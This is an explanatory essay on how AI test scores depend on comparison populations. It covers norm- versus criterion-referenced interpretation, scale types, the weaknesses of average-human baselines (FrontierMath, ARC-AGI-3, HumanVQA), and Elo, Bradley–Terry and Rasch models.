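# Intrinsic scales for AI tests: scoring systems without reference to the population tested

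## What does it mean for a score to depend on who was tested?

Researchers measure artificial intelligence systems by setting questions or tasks, marking the answers and reporting a number. The number is often a comparison with other test-takers. For example, a developer may announce that a model ranks third on a leaderboard, reaches the 90th percentile of people who sat a law exam, or beats the average human. Each of these is a population-relative score, meaning that its value depends on other test-takers' results, so it can change even when the model has not. An intrinsic scale instead takes its units from properties of the tasks. A position on such a scale describes what a system can do, and it does not change when other people or systems are added to the comparison.

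The problem is much older than AI. Between the 1920s and the 1960s, psychologists and educational testers worked out most of the useful distinctions while measuring political attitudes, school subjects and military trainees.

### One set of answers, several scores

A subject is the person or AI system taking a test, and an item is a single question or task on the test. Performance is the share of a test's items that a subject gets right. Ability is an estimated property of the subject that should stay the same when the mix of items changes.

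Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, uses mazes to distinguish performance from ability, which he calls "capability". Performance is the percentage of mazes in a test set that a program solves, so filling the set with tiny mazes raises it. An evaluator can express ability as the size of the largest maze the program solves reliably, which doesn't change when tiny mazes are added. Evaluators can't observe ability directly, so they have to infer it from results, and to do that they need to know how demanding each item is.

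Suppose a test has ten multiplication problems, two at each of five sizes, from one-digit by one-digit to five-digit by five-digit. A subject solves all six problems with numbers of up to three digits, one of the two four-digit problems, and neither of the five-digit problems. The raw score is 7 and performance is 70%.

To turn the 7 into a percentile, a tester needs a comparison group. Suppose group A consists of ten people who scored 2, 2, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 8 and 8. Eight of them did worse than the subject, which puts the subject at the 80th percentile. An IQ-style score uses the same group differently. It sets the group's mean at 100 and its standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread) at 15:

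score = 100 + 15 × (raw score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Group A has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so the subject gets 115. Group B is ten accountants who scored 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9 and 9, with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1. Only one of them did worse than the subject, so against this group the subject drops to the 10th percentile and a score of 85. Adding ten AI systems with perfect scores of 10 to group A would also lower the subject's standing.

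| Way of reporting the same ten answers | Against group A | Against group B | Against group A plus ten perfect scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Percentile | 80th | 10th | 40th |
| IQ-style score | 115 | 85 | 97 |
| What the subject can do | Multiplies three-digit numbers reliably, four-digit numbers about half the time | The same | The same |

The last column is the awkward one for AI, because new systems arrive every few weeks. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) calls a population of AI models a "very volatile" reference point for this reason.

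The raw score stays the same when the group changes, but it can change when the items do. If the tester replaces the two one-digit problems with two more five-digit ones, and the subject fails those too, the score drops from 7 to 5. The description in the bottom row still applies, although two items per size are far too few to support it and a serious test would need dozens. To write such a description, the tester must know in advance which items are harder, and in what respect. For multiplication, the tester can count digits, but legal argument and software design have no measure of difficulty that is as convenient.

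### Norm-referenced and criterion-referenced

The psychologist Robert Glaser gave these two ways of reading a result their usual names in 1963. A norm-referenced reading compares a subject with a group, while a criterion-referenced reading compares the subject with a fixed description of what must be done. *Limited aspects of reality* (Fulcher and Svalberg, 2013) quotes a passage in which Glaser tied criterion-referenced measures to "an absolute standard of quality" and norm-referenced ones to "a relative standard". A year earlier, Glaser and Klaus had used the example of a machinist, who may be an apprentice, a journeyman or a master. One can list the tasks that a machinist at each level must be able to perform, and a measure tied to that list gives a degree of competence "independent of the performance of others".

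Glaser came to the distinction when comparing students with one another stopped being useful, as the education researcher James Popham recounts in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an ASCD article for teachers. During the Second World War, Glaser tested bomber-crew trainees by comparing each with earlier trainees, which works well for filling a limited number of places with the best applicants. In the late 1950s he took up programmed instruction, a method whose designers kept revising their materials until nearly every student learned the content. Scores bunched near the top, so ranking students became pointless and it was natural to report what they had learned instead.

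Popham's example is a spelling test that samples words from a list of 250 hard words. A student who spells 90% of the tested words correctly has mastered about 90% of the list. The same student may be at the 78th, 98th or 30th percentile, depending on how well the comparison group spells.

Popham argues that only the interpretation of a score can be norm-referenced or criterion-referenced, although people often apply these terms to tests. A school district may build a test to find out which mathematical skills its pupils have mastered (a criterion-referenced interpretation), and a few years later use the same test to publish tables comparing pupils with each other (a norm-referenced one). An AI benchmark (a standard test set for AI systems) also allows both interpretations, provided that somebody has described what its items require.

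Popham is right about scores, but the population also shapes the content of the test before anyone computes a score. Designers who want to rank people look for items that spread out their scores, as Fulcher and Svalberg describe. They tend to drop an item that everybody gets right, however important the skill, because it doesn't help them rank anyone.

Many testers came to use the word "criterion" for a pass mark. Fulcher and Svalberg regard this as a corruption of the original idea, in which the criterion was the real-world activity itself. Popham is more forgiving and concedes that Glaser's 1963 essay used the word in both senses. The difference matters because a pass mark can be set on any basis. If a tester sets it at the average result of some sample of people, test-takers are again being compared with a group.

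### Thurstone's yardstick

Thirty-five years before Glaser, the Chicago psychologist L. L. Thurstone set a stricter condition in *Attitudes Can Be Measured*. He wanted to place people on a line from extreme pacifism to extreme militarism. Two or three hundred readers would sort about 80 to 100 written opinions into eleven piles, ordered from one extreme to the other. An opinion's scale value would be the point on the line with half of the readers' placements below it and half above. Other people could then mark the opinions they agreed with, and the average scale value of those opinions would give their own place on the line.

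Militarists and pacifists might sort the opinions differently. Thurstone made agreement between such groups the decisive test of the method, under the heading "The scale must transcend the group measured." Nobody would trust a yardstick whose readings changed depending on whether it was measuring a rug or a picture. He proposed building the scale twice from the same opinions, once with several hundred militarists as sorters and once with several hundred pacifists. If the scale values came out practically the same, the scale could be considered more than a description of the people who sorted the opinions. Until someone did the experiment, Thurstone explicitly treated this agreement as an assumption.

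Every part of this scale, including its unit, relies on human judgement. Thurstone argued that constructing a scale is separate from applying it. A scale constructed by people can still be independent of them, as long as a different group of competent judges would have arrived at the same values.

The same condition applies to tests of ability. The crudest measure of an item's difficulty, the share of people who fail it, does not meet this condition, because most engineers may pass an item that most schoolchildren fail. Item response models, which calculate the chance of success from the subject's ability and the item's difficulty, are one attempt to meet it. Another is to have raters assign demand levels to items using a written rubric. In either case, one can repeat Thurstone's experiment by measuring the items' positions on the scale twice, with two very different groups, and comparing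 the results.

Thurstone required an instrument to be independent of what it measures only within the range of things it is meant for. He expected "queer results", for example, from a scale of attitudes to prohibition in a country where prohibition was not an issue. Burden gives the more extreme example of a written intelligence test given to a dog. The dog scores zero because it cannot read, so the score is no evidence about its intelligence. Whether a test built for people works on a machine is the same kind of question, and defining the units more carefully will not answer it.

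### When "twice as much" has a meaning

A score that doesn't depend on who was tested can still fail to support the arithmetic people do with it. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) sorted scales into four types by how far one can change the numbers without spoiling their use.

On a nominal scale the numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts, and can be swapped freely. On an ordinal scale, such as Stevens's example of mineral hardness, the numbers show only order, so any change that preserves the order is allowed. On an interval scale equal steps also mean equal differences, and only the unit and the zero point can be changed (x′ = ax + b). A ratio scale also has a true zero, so only the unit can be changed (x′ = ax).

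Temperature shows why a scale's zero matters. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius and going from 20 to 30 are both rises of 18 degrees Fahrenheit, so equal differences stay equal. Ratios change, however, because the two scales put zero at different temperatures. In Celsius, 20 degrees is twice 10, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, and 68 is only 1.36 times 50. On the absolute scale, which starts from the lowest possible temperature, they are about 293 and 283, so the warmer is about 3.5% higher. By contrast, a two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank whether we measure in metres, feet, inches or miles.

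Stevens thought that most psychological scales were ordinal. He described intelligence scales as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval ones, with no definition of zero intelligence. A later table of his, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw scores under "ordinal" and standard scores (the family to which IQ belongs) under "interval", with a question mark. Because IQ has no defined zero, an IQ of 140 is not twice an IQ of 70. On a scale with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same results would be 767 and 300.

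*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies the scheme to AI. A leaderboard rank is ordinal, so it shows that model A is better than model B but not by how much. A score from an item response model would be interval. Training time and energy use are ratio quantities, so it is meaningful to say that one system uses twice the energy of another, though this does not imply that it has twice the ability.

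Statisticians have disputed Stevens's scheme for decades, especially as a rule for choosing statistical methods. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that its users ignore both the original criticisms and later developments in data analysis. But it is hard to avoid the narrower lesson that if a claim about two systems changes with the choice of unit or zero, it is partly a claim about that choice.

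### Three properties that come apart

Discussions of AI scores tend to conflate independence from the tested population, independence from the mix of items, and equal units. A scale can have any of these properties without the others.

If a doctor reports a man's height as a number of standard deviations above the national average, each unit stands for the same number of centimetres, but the figure changes when he is compared with another country's population. The ten-step Mohs scale of mineral hardness has fixed positions but unequal steps. Quartz keeps its place however many other stones a geologist scratches, yet the step from 9 to 10 covers a far larger difference in hardness than the step from 8 to 9. The share of correct answers on a fixed test does not depend on who else took it, but it depends heavily on which questions the tester chose. A statistical model can produce ability estimates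 that stay stable when the questions change, but whose zero and unit come from the group of systems that supplied the data.

Equal units are the hardest of the three to secure, even when the task has something to count. In the multiplication test, four-digit numbers have twice as many digits as two-digit numbers, but multiplying two of them by long multiplication takes four times as many single-digit products (sixteen instead of four). Both counts are ratio scales of the task, but neither determines how much more ability the larger problem needs.

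### Units that began with bodies

An intrinsic scale can have a human origin. The foot began as the length of a human foot but is now defined as exactly 0.3048 metres, so a table's length in feet doesn't change if people's feet grow.

Horsepower is the closer parallel, because James Watt adopted it to compare a new kind of machine with the animals it was replacing. Estimates of how much work a horse could do per minute varied widely, from about 23,000 to 44,000 foot-pounds. Watt measured a brewery horse at 32,400 in 1782, and a year later he and his partner Matthew Boulton settled on 33,000. Real horses don't match this figure very well, and a horse can deliver nearly fifteen horsepower for a few seconds. The unit still works because it is a fixed amount of work per minute. An engine of one horsepower can raise 33,000 pounds by one foot in a minute, and an engineer can check this with weights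 and a clock, without testing a horse.

Watt fixed the size of his unit and also defined it by the work an engine can do. A tester can keep scores from drifting by always scoring everyone against the same sample of people from one year. But we still couldn't tell from a score of "six standard deviations above the sample" which tasks the test-taker can do, and if nobody in the sample came near that level, we would have little basis for interpreting it. If Watt had instead reported each engine's percentile among horses, every engine stronger than the strongest horse would have had the same score.

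Scales for length and temperature also rest on agreed, familiar reference points, such as the freezing and boiling of water, and Romero and colleagues see no objection in principle to measuring cognitive abilities the same way. They do point out a difficulty that Watt did not face, since power is one quantity and a mill and a light bulb can share a unit. Memory could be scored by how many numbers someone can hold in mind, and reasoning about one's own thinking by a rubric level. Each may be a sound criterion-referenced scale, but there would still be no way to tell whether a system is stronger in one ability than in the other.

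## Why is average human performance a poor threshold for human-level AI?

James Watt based horsepower on the work of horses but defined it as a fixed amount of work per minute, so the unit no longer depended on how horses performed. Most announcements of "human-level" AI don't define a fixed unit. A developer gives a test to an AI system, finds out how some group of people did on the same test, and treats the group's average as the threshold for human-level performance. Researchers call the group's measured result a human baseline.

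In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter in an OECD volume, Hernández-Orallo calls average human performance a "misleading threshold" and recommends that new tests use an intrinsic scale, "independent of the population to be tested". The average is misleading for several reasons, and fixing one, for example by recruiting a better sample of people, doesn't fix the others.

### The lead can change hands while abilities stay the same

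Suppose a test has easy and hard items. People solve 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, while an AI system solves 80% and 50%. Performance on the whole test is a weighted average:

performance = share of easy items × success rate on easy items + share of hard items × success rate on hard items

People might score 90 on easy items and 30 on the rest, while an AI scores 80 and 50. If 80% of the items are easy, people score 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 overall, and the AI scores 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74.

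| Share of easy items | People | AI system | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | 74% | People |
| 67% | 70% | 70% | Neither |
| 20% | 42% | 56% | AI system |

A newspaper could truthfully report from the top row that AI is still below the human average, and from the bottom row that AI has overtaken it. The people and the AI are the same in both rows, so whoever chose the items decided the result, probably without meaning to.

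This reversal can happen only if one side does better on the easy items and the other does better on the hard ones. If the AI did better on both, changing the mix could alter the size of its lead but couldn't put people ahead. In practice, AI systems have often been uneven enough for the mix to matter. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024), which announced the o1 model, reports its results on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The model answered 93% of the physics questions correctly, but only 69% of the biology and 65% of the chemistry. Its overall score of 77% therefore depends heavily on how many physics questions the set contains.

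*How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how correcting afterwards for the mix of people tested can go wrong. FrontierMath was then a benchmark of 300 mathematics problems, running from undergraduate level to problems that challenge Fields medallists. Epoch AI invited about forty exceptional undergraduates and subject experts to a competition at MIT. They worked in eight teams for four and a half hours on 23 of the problems, with internet access. The average team solved 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best system on the benchmark at the time, solved 22%.

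But 70% of the competition problems were at research level, compared with 40% of the full benchmark. When Epoch AI reweighted the results to match the full benchmark, the human average rose from 19% to about 30%. The same adjustment put o4-mini at about 37%, but o4-mini had already taken the full benchmark and scored only 19%. Epoch AI suspects that the easier problems in the competition were easier than others with the same label. If so, labels such as "graduate level" were too coarse, and an accurate correction would require a measure of each problem's difficulty.

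AI has since far surpassed the results of that contest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 97.6% on FrontierMath's Tier 4. Still, nobody knows with much confidence what the human baseline on the original benchmark was.

### Which people, and under what conditions?

In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed the human baselines used in AI evaluations and found pervasive problems with their methods. According to Romero and colleagues' summary of the review, these included samples that were small or made up of whoever was easiest to recruit, people and models answering different sets of questions, and reports that gave no indication of uncertainty.

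When a comparison is close, a small human sample can be enough to give the wrong result. If ten people take a test and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average extends about 11 points either way. A model that scores 5 points above these ten people's average may well be below the average of the population they came from. A larger sample would narrow the interval, but if everyone in it were a graduate student, its average still might not represent people in general. Romero and colleagues note that AI researchers often recruit graduate students, collaborators or crowd-workers because they are available.

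Even with the right people, human performance depends heavily on the test conditions. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang et al., 2026) tested people on 960 image-question pairs from ten benchmarks, with each question reduced to two possible answers. In one condition, participants saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and their accuracy was 67%. In another, they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked, and accuracy rose to 81%. Of 20 AI models given the same questions, 13 beat the people in the first condition, but only six beat those in the second.

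Human scores after only a glimpse are an unfair baseline for most purposes, and Kang and colleagues recommend the slower condition as the standard. But readers usually can't tell which conditions a published baseline used. Of the 101 benchmark reports that the researchers audited, 52 gave no human baseline, another 28 gave a score without the number of participants, and only one mentioned a time limit.

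Differences in conditions may also explain some large discrepancies between human scores. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human score is 99%. Kang and colleagues' participants scored 61% even in the best condition, perhaps because they could not zoom in. The comparison is rough, since the published figure covers the full benchmark in its original format. But a model that scored 80% would be far below human level by the published figure and far above it by Kang and colleagues' figure.

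An expert baseline has the same weaknesses. To compare o1 with people on GPQA Diamond, OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs, and o1 beat them. The announcement did not say how many experts took part. Romero and colleagues put the average for domain experts at about 70%, and models have since scored far higher, with GPT-6 Astra at 96%. OpenAI wrote that the 2024 result meant o1 was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve, not that it was more capable "in all respects". Later talk of "PhD-level" AI often left out this qualification.

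### Nobody is average at everything

Exceeding the human average takes very little ability in any skill that most people never learn. Fewer than one in a thousand people speak Finnish, for example, so a program that can translate a Finnish menu is already above average.

For skills that most people do have, the share of people that an above-average AI system outperforms depends on how widely human scores vary. Suppose human scores on two tests follow bell curves with an average of 50, and an AI system scores 60 on both. If the standard deviation is 5 on the first test, the system beats about 98% of people. If it is 20 on the second, the system beats about 69%.

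For this reason, Hernández-Orallo prefers percentiles to averages if one has to convert scores using human results. He considers even percentiles a last resort, because each test's weight then depends on how much people vary on it.

Fewer people reach the median on many abilities than on any one of them. If ten abilities were unrelated, half of all people would be at or above the median on any given one, but only one in 1,024 would be at or above it on all ten. Real abilities tend to go together, so the true share would be higher, though it could never exceed half. An AI system that reached the human median in every respect would therefore be more consistently capable than most people, which makes "average" a misleading description of it.

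Baselines that pool several people have the opposite problem. In the FrontierMath competition, 35% of the problems were solved by at least one of the eight teams, nearly twice the average team's 19%. Epoch AI considered the pooled figure too generous, since it gave people several attempts at each problem and o4-mini only one. It considered the average too harsh, since no team had experts in all four advanced fields. Both are defensible measures of human performance on the same 23 problems, and o4-mini's 22% fell between them.

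The same ambiguity affects the ARC tests, which are abstract puzzles on coloured grids meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. A LessWrong post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, cites a study in which 1,729 crowd-workers attempted puzzles from the first version. They averaged 64% on the public evaluation set. But each puzzle was assigned to ten workers, and for 99% of the puzzles at least one of the ten succeeded. It is therefore true both that humans can solve nearly all of these puzzles and that a typical human fails about a third of them.

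### A small program with an IQ of 96

Even if a tester had a perfect sample, ideal conditions and full knowledge of how human scores are spread, it would be unclear whether the test measured the same thing in a machine as in a person.

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines of Perl. The program looked for keywords to identify the type of question. For number series, it checked for familiar patterns, such as adding or multiplying by the same amount each time. For word-completion questions, it searched a word list. On twelve IQ tests it scored between 59 and 112.5, with a mean of 96.27, and it exceeded 100 on eight of them.

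Sanghi and Dowe helped the program by reformatting most of the questions before entering them. When the program could not handle a type of question, such as a picture puzzle, they gave it the score that random guessing would earn on average. The choice of tests also favoured the program, since eight of the twelve came from one author, Hans Eysenck, and it averaged about 106 on those. If each of the five sources counts once, its mean drops to about 83, so its near-average IQ is partly due to the mix of tests.

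A score of 106 on Eysenck's tests means something very different for this program than for a person. A person who can continue number series that well can almost certainly also work out where a man ends up after walking three blocks east and turning right, but the program, a Perl script, had no code for questions about directions. IQ tests can be short because people who do well on a few kinds of problem tend to do well on many others. Test designers learned this by studying people, so they had no reason to expect it of a program.

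Psychologists say that a test has measurement invariance across two groups if the same score indicates the same ability in both. Hernández-Orallo argues that human tests lack this property outside the human population, and sometimes even outside the adult population. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) responded to the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who had challenged AI developers to let their systems take IQ tests and doubted that anyone would accept soon. They pointed out that a Perl program, which a third-year student had written as a project with a quarter of a semester's work, had already reached average scores on some tests.

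They also rejected the idea of keeping only the human tests that machines still fail. Those tests would distinguish people from current machines, as CAPTCHAs do, but there would be no particular reason to think they measured intelligence. They would also need replacing every year as AI improved.

In one respect, this applies less to the AI of 2026 than it did to earlier systems. Hernández-Orallo complained that when people said "AI" could solve two tasks, they usually meant that one system solved the first and a different system solved the second. Today a single model takes dozens of tests in mathematics, programming, science and office work, and its success in one area is better evidence of how it will do in the others than it was for the Perl program.

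Preparation remains a serious problem, because a model may have practised on far more similar questions than any human test-taker could. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the third version of its ARC tests, gives an example. The foundation had sent Google's Gemini 3 an earlier ARC puzzle with numbers in place of colours. In its reasoning, the model matched the numbers to the correct ARC colours, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or the colours. The foundation concluded that the model had seen a great deal of ARC data in training. A score achieved after such preparation is not equivalent to the same score from a person who has not prepared.

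### Well-educated adults, skilled adults and top professionals

Researchers have mostly stopped using the average person as the threshold for human-level AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined levels of performance by percentile. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The comparison includes only people who have the relevant skill, so those who lack it don't lower the threshold. A system's English writing, for example, is compared with that of adults who are fluent and literate in English. However, the levels still depend on the population used for comparison, and they can't distinguish between two superhuman systems.

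*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) uses a different reference person. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten broad abilities, based on a standard psychological theory of human abilities, and weights them equally. Everyone can see these weights, which is better than a mix that depends on which questions a benchmark designer could find. But someone who cared more about memory than mathematics could reasonably choose different weights, and the same system would then get a different total.

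The Forecasting Research Institute used a much higher bar in a survey it reported in June 2026, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) said 2047.

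Because that definition includes the word "every", a system can miss the threshold through weakness in a single field. A system that outperformed 95% of programmers, lawyers and accountants would rate as "expert" or better in each of those fields on the ladder of Morris and colleagues, but it would miss the institute's threshold if it were a mediocre therapist. Two people who agree on everything this system can do may therefore disagree about whether human-level AI has arrived, or date its arrival decades apart. They would learn more from a list of what the system can and can't do than from the threshold.

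### ARC-AGI-3 and its human baseline

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, has an unusually well-documented human baseline. The test consists of small turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid. Players get no instructions and must find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can", and measures efficiency by counting actions.

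Each game has several levels. For a level that the AI completes, the score compares its number of actions, *a*, with a human number, *h*. In the official scorer, as *VISTA* (2026) sets it out, the formula is:

level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (*h* ÷ *a*)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human figure gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A level it doesn't finish scores zero. Each game's score is an average that gives later levels more weight and can't exceed 100%. The total is the mean over all games.

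To find *h*, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game and took the median number of actions among those who completed the level. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished all of it. This is what the foundation means when it writes that humans can solve 100% of the games, although six or more people solved many of them. People who gave up on a level don't affect *h*, but they would score zero for that level under the AI's rules. A score of 100% therefore represents a typical successful player. Many readers take it for average human performance, but the average tester would score well below it.

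The foundation has also changed the human baseline, *h*, which was at first the action count of the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced the change to the median in April 2026, to reduce the effect of lucky runs. Suppose the second-best player took 10 actions on some level, the median player 15 and an AI 20. The AI scores 25% under the old rule and 56% under the new one, for the same moves. The change was sensible, but the AI's action count of 20 doesn't depend on which human baseline is chosen.

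When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures reported in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

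In the standard setup, the model carries only the notes it writes from one turn to the next. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and the software condenses long histories. The adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison, since the human players kept their memories between moves, but one can also argue for the standard setup because it treats every developer's model alike. ARC Prize now reports both. The same model's scores in the two setups differ by about 30 points, which is much larger than most of the differences that people announce as milestones.

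An action count doesn't include money or the model's thinking between moves, which has no time limit. In the adapted setup, Astra at its highest reasoning setting beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) accepts that human action counts can reveal differences that a pass rate alone misses, but warns against treating human-like efficiency as the definition of good reasoning.

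The score is also capped just above the human baseline. A system that uses half as many actions as *h* gets the same 1.15 as one that uses a tenth as many, and the limit of 100% per game removes most of the remaining credit for beating the baseline. *VISTA* therefore reports total actions alongside the official score, so that readers can distinguish runs with the same score. On a fixed set of games, this total can be calculated without human players.

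ARC Prize does not consider Astra to be AGI. Its launch paper had already described the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target" that requires new versions of the test. This is close to what Dowe and Hernández-Orallo predicted for any test whose designers choose items because people find them easy and machines don't.

### Why the critics still compare AI with people

Some questions about AI call for a comparison with people. For example, an employer deciding whether to automate a job wants to know whether a system does it better than the staff. Romero and colleagues criticise the average at length, but still call comparison with humans critical for knowing when AI can automate human tasks and for informing policymakers and the public about risks. Such comparisons are also easier for most of us to interpret than a benchmark score of 62%, because we have a fair idea of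 what a person can do.

Risk assessment relies on the same comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to report human results and describe any differences between the human test and the AI's. It asks developers without a human baseline to explain why and give another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement. A score of 40% on a virology test is hard to act on without knowing whether specialists score 30% or 90%.

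Good comparisons between AI and humans rarely involve the average human. A hospital considering an AI system for reading X-rays needs the error rates of its own radiologists on the same images, with their usual equipment and time. It also needs to know how much the radiologists differ, and which kinds of image they and the AI each get wrong. The average adult's error rate is irrelevant to that decision. But amateurs are an important comparison group for a company worried that its model might help them build a weapon.

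Romero and colleagues want to define tasks without reference to people, but still use people for comparison. They would first describe how demanding each item is, then estimate what share of the world's population can meet each level of demand. They argue that difficulty for humans and difficulty for machines are related, citing evidence that humans and machines make correlated errors when difficulty is measured well. On simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, success falls along a similar curve for both as the problems get harder. With such a measure, we could compare a new system with accountants, schoolchildren or the whole world without changing the description of what the system can do.

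## Can scores built by comparing AI systems with one another be made stable?

Evaluators can avoid the problems with human baselines by comparing AI systems only with each other, as most leaderboards already do. This is quick, since a model can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon, and statisticians have spent a century working out how to turn such comparisons into a scale. Whether the scores remain stable when new systems are added depends on the method and on assumptions that often don't hold for AI systems.

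### A population that keeps changing

Psychologists standardise an IQ test on a large sample of people. Human abilities change slowly, so a second sample a year later would have nearly the same mean and spread. Burden doubts that AI systems form a population in this sense. Frontier models are expensive to train, so companies make only a few at each scale before moving on to larger ones. Nobody knows how similar two models with the same design and training data would be, or whether a fine-tuned copy should count as a new member of the population. Testers usually estimate an item's difficulty from how many subjects fail it, and Burden expects these estimates to change too often to be useful for AI systems.

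Many more models exist now than when Burden wrote in 2024. Epoch AI's September 2026 table of scores contains well over a hundred. But they are far from independent draws, since many are different sizes of one design or successive updates of one model. OpenAI, for example, added three versions of GPT-5.6 on one day in July.

Psychologists use factor analysis to find a few underlying abilities that account for results on many tests. Its results for language models have differed between studies. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 language models, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In the same year, David Ilić analysed 1,232 models from a public leaderboard and found one dominant general factor. The two analyses used different tests as well as different models, so the change of population may not fully explain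 the difference. In people, by contrast, researchers have found a general factor in many cultures, as Burden notes.

### Ranks and Elo ratings

A model's rank, like a percentile, falls whenever better models come out. Ranks also record progress poorly, because a company that releases an improvement in ten small steps, rather than all at once, creates ten new leaders instead of one.

Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players, contain more information. The difference between two ratings gives the expected result of a game:

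expected score of A against B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. After each game, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unexpected. For example, a player rated 1400 has about a 24% chance of beating one rated 1600. Under a typical rule, the stronger player would take about five points for winning, and the weaker player would take about fifteen.

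AI leaderboards such as LMArena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, use the Bradley–Terry model. It has the same formula as Elo but fits all the ratings together instead of updating them after each vote.

Only the differences between ratings matter, since adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave every prediction unchanged. The average rating therefore depends on who joins and leaves. If weak players lose points to the others and then retire, the remaining players have a higher average rating without having improved.

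Differences between ratings are more stable than the ratings, but only if a single strength for each model explains every result. Suppose model A beats model B in 70% of their contests. Against model C, A wins 50% and B wins 80%. If every pair meets equally often, A wins 60% of its contests overall and B wins 55%, so A has the higher rating. If C's developer then releases two near-copies of C, A's overall win rate falls to 55% and B's rises to 67.5%. B overtakes A, even though neither model has changed and A still beats B 70% of the time.

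On a leaderboard with human voters, the ratings depend on who votes as well as on which models are compared. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six models and two electorates. In the first electorate, 60% of voters rank the models from *a* to *f* and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. The second consists of ten equal groups with more varied tastes. The share of voters who prefer any one model to any other is the same in both electorates, so the Bradley–Terry rankings are identical. But if users can try only the top three models, everyone in the second electorate finds their favourite, while 40% of the first are left with the three they like least.

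Elo ratings suit chess because being good at chess largely consists of beating opponents, but most work has no opponent. We can use programming systems' ratings against one another to predict which is likely to do better, but not to determine which programs each can write.

### Rasch's model and why the items cancel out

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a way around this in 1960. His model is the simplest of the item response models, and it puts subjects and items on one line. It works with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1. The model takes the natural logarithm of the odds and sets it equal to a difference:

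log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

Now let subjects A and B attempt the same item, and subtract one equation from the other:

(ability of A − difficulty) − (ability of B − difficulty) = ability of A − ability of B

The difficulty cancels out, so the model predicts the same gap in log-odds between A and B on every item, however easy or hard. In the following example, A's odds are always three times B's.

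| Item | B succeeds | A succeeds | B's odds | A's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 90% | 3 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 1 to 3 | 1 to 1 |
| 4 | 10% | 25% | 1 to 9 | 1 to 3 |

A leads by 15 percentage points on the first and last items and by 25 on the middle two, so its lead in performance depends on the mix of items. The gap in ability is the logarithm of 3, about 1.1, whichever items the tester uses.

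Abilities cancel out in the same way when a tester compares two items by counting only the occasions on which a subject solves exactly one of them. For B, the chance of solving item 1 but not item 2 is 0.75 × 0.50 = 37.5%, and the chance of the reverse is 0.25 × 0.50 = 12.5%. For A, the chances are 0.90 × 0.25 = 22.5% and 0.10 × 0.75 = 7.5%. The ratio is 3 to 1 for both subjects. A tester could therefore measure how much harder item 2 is using only weak subjects or only strong ones, and get the same answer apart from sampling error. Thurstone wanted this property in his attitude scale. The tester still has to choose a zero, for example by giving one item a difficulty of 0.

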